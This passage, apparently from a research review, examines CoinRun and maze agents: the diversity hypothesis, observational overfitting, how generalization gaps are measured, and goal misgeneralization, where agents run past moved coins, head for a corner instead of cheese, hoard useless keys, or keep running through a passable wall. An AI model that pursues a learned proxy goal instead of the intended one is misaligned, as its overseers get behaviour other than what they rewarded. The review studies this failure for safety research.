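Hilton and colleagues ran these experiments to test the diversity hypothesis, which their work on the main agent had suggested. It holds that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. With only a few game levels, the network can succeed by memorising details, so training does not favour features that also work on other levels. They hold less strictly to the claim that diversity is sufficient, because a feature must also be useful for the task. They think the scores support the hypothesis but still consider it highly unproven.

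CoinRun varies at only one level of abstraction, the layout of objects. The third convolutional layer, where the interpretable features were, detects objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules, so the earlier layers seem to contain mostly memorised colour patterns, and the later ones contain combinations of objects that are hard to decipher. Even 100,000 layouts leave some things unvaried, such as the coin's position at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents coped with moved coins after training had varied the coin's position.

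Clear object features in an agent trained on a few similar levels would be evidence against the "only if" half of the hypothesis, and Hilton and colleagues ask whether very large networks might develop them. The "if" half would be in doubt if varied training regularly produced features that people couldn't interpret. However, the hypothesis includes no independent measure of "diverse enough", so a defender could always reply that a failed case needed more diversity.

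In one such case from their own work, they retrained the agent with randomly generated pictures for the game's objects, hoping this would help them synthesise images showing what each feature detects. It made no noticeable difference. They suspect that the agent could still succeed with simple pixel shortcuts, and that researchers should therefore judge diversity against what the task requires. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

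Evidence from photo classifiers also counts against a broad version of the hypothesis. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people example images for a unit in a network and asked which of two further images would activate it more strongly. They collected over 130,000 answers about nine networks. With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network, where guessing would give 50. Training on 400 million images instead of 1 million did not help. But a million photographs may already be diverse enough, much as CoinRun scores level off after 30,000 levels. Comparing classifiers trained on a few hundred photographs with classifiers trained on a few hundred thousand would match the CoinRun experiment more closely.

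### Observational overfitting

An agent overfits when it learns details of its training levels that don't carry over to new ones. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where these details are part of the observation but don't affect how the game works.

Their first example is *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with 47 training levels and a reward for moving right. Saliency maps highlighted the timer, clouds and background textures. Because the game is deterministic, the timer correlates with the character's progress. Song and colleagues then trained an agent that received only the scoreboard with the timer, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. The scoreboard was therefore enough to succeed on those levels, but this doesn't show that the ordinary agent used it. Covering the scoreboard during training gave more direct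 evidence. The average score on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, with a standard deviation between runs of about 40. These gains are modest, so the timer was at most part of the problem.

To isolate the effect, they wrote the observation as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here, s is the true state of the game and θ identifies the level. The function f produces the features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the positions of the character and monsters. The function g produces features that depend on the level, such as the scenery, and h combines the two into one observation. The rules and rewards are the same in every level. Since g also depends on the state, an agent can learn to infer its position from the scenery of a familiar level, but the same inference will be wrong in other levels.

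A one-number version of their simplest case shows how training goes wrong. Suppose the ideal action is −s, the observation contains f = s and g = s, and the policy is

$$a = k_1 f + k_2 g$$

On this level, any weights that add up to −1 give perfect play. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent updates them equally because their inputs are identical, and both end at −½. On a new level where g = −s, the two terms cancel and the agent does nothing. Training on both levels would fix this, because only k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 0 work on both. In the full version, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the training levels can't remove the unwanted part of the policy.

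Their main experiments scaled this up. In a standard control problem with linear rules, the drop in performance on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. Adding linear layers reduced the drop, even though a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single one can. They also trained PPO agents on simulated control tasks with 10 levels each, giving the policy 30 useful inputs and 100 irrelevant ones. The agents improved on new levels in some tasks, including balancing a pole, but not in others.

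In a further test, the policy received only the output of g, rendered as an image, so it could succeed only by memorising levels. On the linear control problem, a small three-layer network memorised 30 levels but not 50, a deeper network memorised two but not five, and the largest network failed even with two. A network with more parameters therefore does not necessarily memorise more. The three networks rank in the opposite order for success on new CoinRun levels, with the largest doing best.

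These experiments keep the useful and irrelevant inputs in fixed, separate places. In CoinRun the two overlap and move, and new levels also have new layouts. The experiments show that irrelevant inputs alone can cause failures on new levels, but not how many of CoinRun's failures they cause.

### What the generalization gap measures

The usual measure of overfitting is the generalization gap, the average return on the training levels minus the average return on new levels from the same generator:

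$$\text{gap} = J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{new}}$$

Garcin and colleagues prove an upper limit for the gap that links it to recognising levels:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A; L)}$$

Here |L| is the number of training levels, D is twice the largest possible size of the value (20 in CoinRun), and I is the information that the actor's features Z_A carry about which level it is in. If the features identify the level perfectly, I is the natural logarithm of the number of levels. The limit on the gap is then about 6.1 points out of 10 for 100 levels, but only 0.3 for 100,000. With enough levels, even an actor that recognises every level can't have a large gap.

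A small gap between training and test performance does not mean that an agent plays well. Cobbe and colleagues trained a three-layer network on unlimited CoinRun levels, and it still failed about one level in ten, solving 90.9 percent in training and 90.0 percent in testing.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) shows that the gap also depends on how researchers run the test. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and tested each agent in two ways. In the "sampled" test, the agent drew its actions from the policy's probabilities, as in training. In the "greedy" test, it always took the most probable action. Keshari also measured the score of a player that presses keys at random on the same levels. The table shows results for three of the games, averaged over six training runs.

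| Game | Player | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Agent, sampled | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 |
| CoinRun | Agent, greedy | 3.76 | 3.57 | 0.19 |
| CoinRun | Random | 2.94 | 3.28 | −0.34 |
| Miner | Agent, sampled | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 |
| Miner | Agent, greedy | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Miner | Random | 1.24 | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| Heist | Agent, sampled | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
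| Heist | Agent, greedy | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Heist | Random | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

In Miner, greedy play makes the agent worse than a random player on new levels, so although it cuts the gap by more than half, the smaller gap is not a sign of better generalization. Greedy play can help by removing unlucky draws, and in Fruitbot it raised the score on new levels from 22.89 to 25.79. Keshari suggests that a greedy agent can repeat the same failing moves, while one that samples its moves would eventually reach the goal by chance. Another possible cause is that several Procgen keys do the same thing, so a preferred move can lose because its probability is split among them. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent keys did not fix the greedy agents in CoinRun, Miner or Heist, which favours the first explanation without proving it.

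The random player can't overfit, so its gap of 0.39 in Heist must come from chance or from easier training levels. Subtracting that gap from the sampled agent's reduces it from 1.54 to 1.15. On new levels, the sampled Heist agent did no better than the random player. Agents trained for 25 million steps instead of 8 million, with a larger batch size, scored 6.94 on training levels but only 3.00 on new ones, so their large gap does reflect learning that failed to transfer.

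These details often go unstated. Keshari checked the code of 12 Procgen projects and found that 11 test on new levels. All 11 sample the actions of their PPO-type agents, and nine do so without an explicit choice in the test code. Procgen picks the test levels at random unless the researcher fixes the seed. In one Heist comparison of two network designs, the p-value for the difference on new levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three random draws of test levels.

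Keshari's CoinRun agents failed about 43 percent of both the training levels and the new levels, so the gap between the two was almost zero. Memorised backgrounds can't explain most of those failures, because memorising them would have helped on the training levels. Short training is a likelier cause, since these agents trained for 8 million steps and Hilton and colleagues' main agent trained for about 2 billion.

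The 100-level agents, by contrast, had a gap of about 37 percentage points. Reliance on the background could explain this, but so could memorised routes or a failure to recognise hazards in new places. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could change only the background of a training level. If the action probabilities shift and the character starts to die, the actor was relying on the background. If the actor plays as before, the new layouts are more likely to be the cause.

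## CoinRun: the coin that was visible and ignored

Training on more levels removes much of the overfitting in CoinRun, but the game puts the coin at the far right of every level, next to the end wall. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) moved the coin and found that a skilled agent mostly ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the team's 2022 revision of that paper, added experiments on the critic. Those experiments matter here because earlier attribution maps from Hilton and colleagues indicated that the coin raised the critic's forecast, which seems hard to reconcile with an agent that ignores coins.

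### The moved coin

The agent trained with PPO on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version for 200 million steps. Like most Procgen agents, it had no memory. For the test, Koch and colleagues put the coin at a random place that the character could reach. The character still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

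Reaching the end of a level earns no reward in this game. Videos on the website *Goal Misgeneralization*, which accompanies a later replication, show similar agents reaching the far end and staying there until the level times out with zero reward.

In ordinary levels, an agent gains little by learning about coins. The coin is off the screen for most of a level, and until it appears the agent's best option is to keep going right. Once it appears, going to the coin and continuing right require nearly the same actions. Koch and colleagues suspect that training favours the rule "keep going right" because it is so simple in terms of actions. They also list other conditions that make an agent more likely to learn a proxy, such as when the proxy reward comes more often than the true reward or is easier to predict.

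### Capable, but after the wrong thing

This is a case of goal misgeneralization. The agent still acts capably in a new kind of situation, but it earns little reward because its behaviour serves a goal other than the one rewarded in training. Koch and colleagues first called this an "objective robustness failure" and later adopted the current name.

Koch and colleagues take their definition of "goal" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. They do not assume that the network contains a representation of the goal. Saying that the CoinRun agent has the goal of reaching the end of the level therefore describes only where it goes, and leaves open whether the network failed to recognise the moved coin or recognised it and kept going.

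In the 2022 version, the team made the definition more exact with a framework called agents and devices. The idea is to ask which of two kinds of program would be more likely to produce a recorded run τ. An "agent" heads for some goal R, with a proportion ε of random moves. A "device" follows a fixed rule that links what is directly in front of it to an action. Since nobody knows the goal in advance, the calculation averages over all candidates and over all values of ε:

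$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} \eta(R) \int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau \mid R)\, d\varepsilon$$

Here η(R) is the prior weight of goal R. The probability for devices is a similar average over rules. A run counts as goal misgeneralization if it looks much more like an agent's than a device's but earns little reward.

The team tested this on a 20 by 20 grid. In one set of runs, the character went straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that these runs came from an agent. In another set, the character wandered at random until it happened to cross a familiar path, then followed it to the goal, and the probability was about 0.07. The method separated the two kinds of failure, but the team had constructed the runs by hand to be clear examples, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, people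 still have to judge which kind of failure occurred by watching the agent play.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must also be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation. The paper's provisional test of capability is whether a little extra training would make the system do so. In CoinRun, one could briefly retrain the old agent on levels with moved coins and compare it with one trained from scratch. If the old agent learned to fetch coins much faster, it would have the capability, though the speed-up could come from its skill at jumping as well as from any ability to recognise coins.

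A low score alone cannot establish goal misgeneralization, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also measures how well an agent does on levels where the proxy and the true goal coincide, and how much reward it would have received if the proxy had been the reward. An agent that does well on both measures but badly on the true goal still has its skills. In slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure, in which the agent loses its skills, by changing the contrast of the agent's image.

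In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the reward was equally consistent with either goal, and the CoinRun agent could not have known which one its designers intended. One could therefore object that the agent made no mistake. Koch and colleagues accept that the goal was ambiguous but reply that this ambiguity is the problem, because realistic tasks are also likely to contain proxies that correlate with the reward until something changes.

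Shah and colleagues also found the failure where training did contain the distinguishing information. In one of their grid games, apples earn points, monsters take points away, and shields earn nothing but protect the agent from monsters. They trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around. In longer episodes, it kept collecting many shields after the monsters were gone, even though in training it had been rewarded for eating apples and never for picking up shields.

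Another example from Shah and colleagues bears more directly on ignored information. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When they gave it a partner that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent followed that partner too and did far worse than a random policy, even though its observation included the penalties it was receiving. When they turned the image upside down instead, the agent got stuck, which is a capability failure.

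### Separating the coin from the wall in training

If the agent ignores coins because they always appear next to walls, separating the two during training should help. Koch and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of cases, then tested them all with the coin always placed at random. They counted how often each agent missed the coin and reached the end, and how often it died or got stuck. Agents trained with more random coin placement ran past the coin less often.

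Surprisingly, the smallest amount of randomisation was enough to change what most of the agent's behaviour was directed at. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented the same results on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter adamShimi read the graph as showing that randomising the coin in 2 percent of levels cut these failures to about a third.

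adamShimi also noticed that deaths and stuck characters became more common, and suggested that such an agent may have learned that running right is not enough without becoming good at the alternative. Another possibility is that fetching a coin from an awkward ledge is simply more dangerous than running past it. Either way, a fall in goal misgeneralization does not translate one for one into collected coins, so it makes sense to report the two kinds of failure separately.

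Shah and colleagues repeated the moved-coin experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and almost 100 million training levels. They averaged the results over ten training runs. The agent again went to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle. So neither a lack of memory nor a shortage of level layouts can be the main reason for the failure.

Their remedy was also different: they moved the coin a short way in many levels rather than anywhere in a few. They drew its position from the last 20 percent of the level in steps of 10 percent, which allows only three positions. Agents trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level. This fits the diversity hypothesis of Hilton and colleagues in one respect, because the variety that helped was in the coin's position, which had always stayed the same.

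An agent that ignores coins will still hit some of them because they lie along its route. To see how much of the reward came from these accidental hits, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and tested the agent trained on ordinary levels. It earned nearly identical average rewards whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it collected moved coins only by chance. Average reward is a coarse measure, though, because a coin could alter a few of the agent's jumps without changing how often the character touches it. Comparing the action probabilities for the same frame with and without the coin would be a more sensitive test of the actor.

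### The maps that gave the coin credit

The agent that Hilton and colleagues studied seemed to pursue coins, since its coin feature usually raised the critic's forecast. jbkjr and Langosco ran the published network on levels where the coin had been moved. Like their own agent, it headed right to the end of the level and got the coin only when it ran into it by accident.

Next, jbkjr and Langosco applied the attribution tools to the changed levels, where the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. They also computed a new set of features from these levels. Several features included many coins, but some mixed the coins with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground. No feature seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. They concluded that the network was sensitive to the coin in some way, though these results did not make clear how.

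Jacob Hilton, lead author on *Understanding RL Vision*, replied under the post with several reasons for caution about the new maps, which can easily be read as showing that the agent ignored the coin because the coin had lost its value. Hilton did not doubt the behaviour itself and agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

Hilton first noted that the experiment mixed two versions of the game. The network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the changed levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the painted speed squares, so the coin's position was not the only change. The missing squares could matter for the coin feature in particular, because it also responds to the horizontal speed square. Hilton added that trained networks were available for both versions, so anyone could repeat the comparison using a single version.

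Another problem was that jbkjr and Langosco had used the changed levels both to select the most important directions in the hidden layer and to compute the attributions. If the original coin direction still contributed to the forecast, but less than before, the factorisation might leave it out in favour of stronger directions, and there would seem to be no coin feature any more. Hilton suggested selecting the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on the changed ones.

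The mixed features are also weaker evidence than they look, because the example patches show only a feature's strongest responses. Coins may appear in most of these patches even if the feature gives coins a small weight, so a panel full of coins and buzzsaws does not show how the feature responds to a typical coin.

Hilton's remaining point bears most directly on diagnosis. Suppose the coin's attribution really did fall. The attribution of an activation is its strength multiplied by the average effect that it has on the forecast along the path, so either factor could be responsible. With invented numbers, say the coin channel has an activation of 2 on an ordinary level and an average effect of 0.02:

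$$2 \times 0.02 = 0.04$$

On a changed level, the attribution might fall to 0.01 in two ways:

$$0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2 \times 0.005 = 0.01$$

Two different faults would produce identical maps. In the calculation on the left, the early layers respond weakly to a coin in an unfamiliar place, so the network only partly recognises it. In the one on the right, the early layers detect the coin as well as ever, but the later layers use that information less, so the coin has little effect on the critic's output. Hilton expected a mixture of both.

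Researchers can measure the two factors separately by recording the coin channel's activation on ordinary and changed levels. They could also copy the normal activation into a changed level at the coin's position. If the forecast then rises as it would near the end wall, the later layers still use the signal and the loss is mostly in detection. If the forecast stays flat, the loss is in the later layers.

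The later layers may mishandle a coin that the character has missed. Hilton and colleagues note that on ordinary levels coins never appear in the left half of the image, because the character can't get past one. On a changed level, a missed coin moves into the left half. The convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, so they may well still respond to it. But the fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, and they were never trained on images with a coin on the left.

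### Why maps of ordinary levels cannot settle the matter

The maps of ordinary levels avoid these complications because the network was trained on such levels, but the coin and the wall always appear together there. Statisticians call inputs that vary together collinear, and training fixes their combined effect but not how that effect divides between them.

Hilton and colleagues had raised this problem when trying to explain why some attributions had an unexpected sign, such as a buzzsaw with positive and negative attribution side by side. In their example, the forecast should rise by 2 percent when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 percent each for the coin and the long wall, add 3 percent for the coin and subtract 1 percent for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 percent for the wall. All three give the same forecasts on ordinary levels, so training on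 the reward doesn't favor any of them.

If the network were as simple as this, with one clean signal for the coin and one for the wall, attribution would at least reveal which division a particular network had adopted. Real features can depend on combinations, and then even this breaks down. Let c be 1 when the coin is in view and w be 1 when the wall is, and suppose the rise in the forecast is

$$\Delta V = 2cw$$

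in percent. This network responds only to a coin and a wall together. Integrated gradients give the coin

$$1 \times \int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 1$$

and the wall also gets 1. The map is exactly the same as for the network that adds 1 percent for each, but the two networks respond differently to a coin that is away from the wall.

| How the critic works | Coin's attribution on an ordinary level | Rise for a coin alone | Rise for a wall alone |
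|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds 3 for the coin, subtracts 1 for the wall | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Adds 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Adds 2 only if both are in view | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A coin with positive attribution on an ordinary level may therefore contribute nothing to the forecast elsewhere. The real network may have depended on such combinations. The yellow-brown background shape that it once mistook for a coin was next to a wall. This is a single frame, and Hilton and colleagues do not report testing the shape without the wall, so it is only a reason to investigate further.

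A coin without a wall and a wall without a coin, shown in the last two columns of the table, are the cases that would distinguish the possibilities. No ordinary level has a coin without a wall, and creating a wall without a coin requires removing the coin from a level.

### The critic with and without a coin

Koch and colleagues made this comparison for their own agent in the 2022 version. They collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view, and averaged the critic's estimates for each group. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

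Of the four rows in the table, only the one that attributes all the value to the wall fits this pattern. If a high estimate had required both the coin and the wall, the critic's estimate at the end of the level would have dropped when the coin was missing. If the critic had assigned value to the coin independently of the wall, its estimate would have risen for a coin in the middle of the level. The critic had learned to assign high value to a proxy, the end of the level.

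The team also made saliency maps for this critic with the method of Simonyan and colleagues, which takes plain derivatives with respect to the pixels. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws stood out occasionally. The team looked only at the size of the derivatives because their signs were hard to interpret. They say the maps alone show that the wall matters more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat, a question the team resolved with the averages.

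Because the test compares averages, it could miss an effect if the coin raises the critic's estimate in some frames and lowers it in others. It would also miss an effect much smaller than the error bars. The test measures only the critic's output, and the averages would look the same whether the network detected every coin but didn't use the information or failed to detect coins away from the wall. Researchers would have to look at the hidden layers to tell which was happening.

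The result also doesn't show that the earlier maps were wrong. Hilton and colleagues trained a different network, with far fewer convolutional layers, for ten times as many steps and on another version of the game. The two critics may have assigned value differently to the coin and the wall. jbkjr and Langosco showed that both networks run past moved coins, but the comparison of 950 images covered only the critic that Koch and colleagues trained. Repeating it on the network from *Understanding RL Vision* would show whether that critic assigned value to coins or only to coins beside walls.

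### The wall that the agent ran through

The actor might have learned the same proxy as the critic. Koch and colleagues could not check this in ordinary levels, because the end wall stops the character where the critic's estimate is highest, so they made the wall passable. If the actor pursued what the critic valued, the character should stop at the wall or turn back after passing through it.

The character reached the wall in 114 runs and continued through it to the right every time, so the true rate of stopping on levels of this kind is unlikely to be above about 3 percent. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked at about the 35th step, when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the character kept running.

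Koch and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. They describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because moving right stands in for reaching the wall, which stands in for reaching the coin.

The way PPO works helps explain this split between the actor and the critic. In training, the level ended as soon as the character took the coin, so the character never moved past the wall. The actor was rewarded for moving right in every successful run and never had to learn when to stop. The critic learned that a reward follows soon after the wall comes into view. These two rules conflicted only when the wall became passable. By then training was over, so the critic's falling estimate could not change the actor. If training had continued on these levels, the fall would have produced negative advantages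 and made running through the wall less probable.

The actor and critic share their convolutional layers, so both had the same visual features, and their disagreement must come from how the final layers used them. This disagreement is the clearest evidence against explaining an action with a map of the critic, because even a perfect map of why the critic's estimate peaked at the wall would have led to a wrong prediction about what the character would do there. Koch and colleagues add that the actor could go wrong in this way even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

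"Move right" is also a hypothesis about the actor, and a passable wall tests only part of it, because an agent that follows open ground or avoids standing still would also have run through. A mirrored level, where the only way forward leads left, could test it further, but the agent might get stuck because the level would be so unfamiliar.

Retellings tend to leave out these details. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which uses the experiment in an argument about far more powerful systems, states that the agent learned the goal "go to the end of the level". That describes the behavior well on levels with a solid wall. The result with the passable wall counts against it as a description of the actor, which did not treat the old end of the level as a place to stop. The experiment does establish that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal, which is what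 the paper's argument needs. It cannot show how often the same thing happens in large systems, because it tested a small agent in a platform game.

A policy that people can read directly would reduce the guesswork. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study in a small grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The policy is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Reading the tree was enough to see that the agent had learned to solve this one layout rather than to look for the goal, and tests with the goal and the lava in other places confirmed it. The study presents the case as goal misgeneralization, but the agent got stuck in those tests, so under the definition of Koch and colleagues it looks more like a capability failure.

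## Maze agents: corner, colour or cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes, and three of the agents pursued the wrong target when the maze changed. Other researchers later examined two of these cases and reached a different diagnosis for each. An agent that seemed to prefer colour to shape often had only one of the two test objects in its image. An agent that passed by the cheese had a network that tracked the cheese's location.

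### Three maze experiments

In the first experiment, a mouse searches a randomly generated maze for a piece of cheese, the only source of reward. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner, much as the CoinRun agent ran past its coin. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region at the top right, and varied the size of that region from 1 to 16. Going to the corner no longer reliably earned the reward, but agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which shows that agents can learn to rely on a proxy even when it is imperfect during training.

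In the second experiment, a yellow diagonal line in a random place replaced the cheese, so the reward was not tied to any location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs, leaving out cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. This looks like a preference for colour over shape. It is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the mouse to seek lines, and the training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow objects.

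The third experiment, Keys and Chests, adapts the Procgen game Heist. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easy proxy because the agent came across them more often than it earned the reward.

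The agent also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach keys it had already collected, which the game displays as icons at the top right of the image. A preference for keys explains this only if the network also treated an icon outside the maze as a key inside it. Moving the icons to another corner would test this explanation, because an agent attracted to the icons would follow them, while one attracted to the location would keep pushing towards the top right.

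### The red line that was often missing

An agent can only prefer a gem to a line if its observation contains both. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that at least one was often missing. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image erased the line in about half of them and the gem in about 20 percent. Each object that remained was one to four coloured pixels.

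A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and an agent with no colour preference goes to whichever one is visible, choosing at random if both or neither are. Only the gem is visible in 40 percent of mazes, both are in 40 percent, and neither is in 10 percent. The agent would then reach the gem first in

$$0.4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) = 0.65$$

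or 65 percent of runs. An agent that always took a visible gem would reach 85 percent on the same assumptions. The missing lines therefore made the original result look more striking than it was, but they probably don't account for all of the 89 percent.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the problem by building a simpler maze. It is always 5 by 5 squares, its objects have pure colours, and it has no dead ends, so neither object can block the way to the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. This let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

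The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. The agents differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. The researchers recorded which object each agent reached first and how long it took, so that they could tell a changed goal from a loss of skill. A trained agent needed four steps on average, compared with 96 for a random one. Agents heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20 percent of the time, so the researchers counted reaching one object first in 80 percent of runs as a full preference.

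Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the test used a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this change, because neither line is yellow.

The likely explanation is the way a computer stores colour. The agent's image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can earn the whole reward by looking for the line in either the red or the green channel alone. Which of the two it uses is arbitrary, but on a black background it determines which test objects the agent can detect.

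| Channel the agent relies on | Red line against yellow gem | Green line against yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both are visible, and the line has the trained shape | Only the gem is visible |
| Green | Only the gem is visible | Both are visible, and the line has the trained shape |

On this account, an agent that relies on the green channel picks the gem over the red line because it can't detect the line, even though the line is in the observation. This is the second of the five causes of failure, and the agent does not weigh colour against shape.

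The original background textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which could make one channel more useful than another. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines then looked much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they used both channels. Agents that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56).

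This is good evidence for the channel explanation, though it comes entirely from behaviour. A more direct test would be to blank one colour channel in a trained agent's input and see whether the agent still finds the yellow line.

Some results don't fit. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that shape also mattered to it. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization here, but the agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not explain this. One guess is that the yellow line also produces a signal in the green channel, where no goal had appeared before, so each network's response depended on weights that training had left more or less random.

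Changing the random seed alone could also produce rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still moved capably. A researcher who had trained just that agent would have described the method's effects quite differently.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach crosses, diamonds, plus signs or rings in several colours, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, the reverse of the original result, and crosses had the strongest influence. The shapes were much easier to tell apart than in the original experiment because each maze square measured 16 by 16 pixels. This may explain the difference, but the networks and training also differed, and each agent had only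 one seed.

Most of these agents trained on one goal and then another. After the second stage, they were still attracted to features of the first goal, even features the second goal lacked. An agent's latest training may therefore not fully explain what it pursues.

### Inside a network that passes the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the networks from the corner experiment in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes fetched it, sometimes headed for the corner and sometimes reached neither.

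They first looked for properties of the maze that predict the outcome. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some point, which they call the decision square. They then fitted a logistic regression with three distances:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \sigma(b - w_1 d_1 - w_2 d_2 - w_3 d_3)$$

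Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance between those two points. The function σ turns any number into a probability. All three weights were positive, so the agent was less likely to get the cheese when any of the distances was longer. The regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the agent gets the cheese.

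Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts, and that seeing the cheese nearby helps trigger its pursuit of the cheese. The second claim rests on d₃, which should not matter to an agent that only counts steps. The evidence is fairly weak. Leaving out d₃ lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 percent, while leaving out d₁ lowers it to 75.9 percent. Mini and colleagues also fitted the regression to 13 networks trained with different cheese regions. More steps to the cheese made success less likely in all of them, but d₃ had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one.

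They then examined the network's hidden layers. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. They identified 11 channels by eye whose activations marked the cheese's position and moved with it. To test this, they ran the network on two mazes and copied the activations of those 11 channels from one run into the other. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this should change the agent's behaviour only when the cheese is in different places in the two mazes.

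Over 200 mazes, copying the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases. Copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11 percent, so the channels also carry some other information. The contrast was smaller when averaged over every free square of 30 mazes, where action probabilities changed by 1.26 percent with the cheese in a random position and 0.88 percent with it in the same position. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent.

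Mini and colleagues also edited the activations by hand. They set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a channel numbered 55, to +5.5, as if there were cheese at that point. The mouse often went there, sometimes ignoring the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each target square:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

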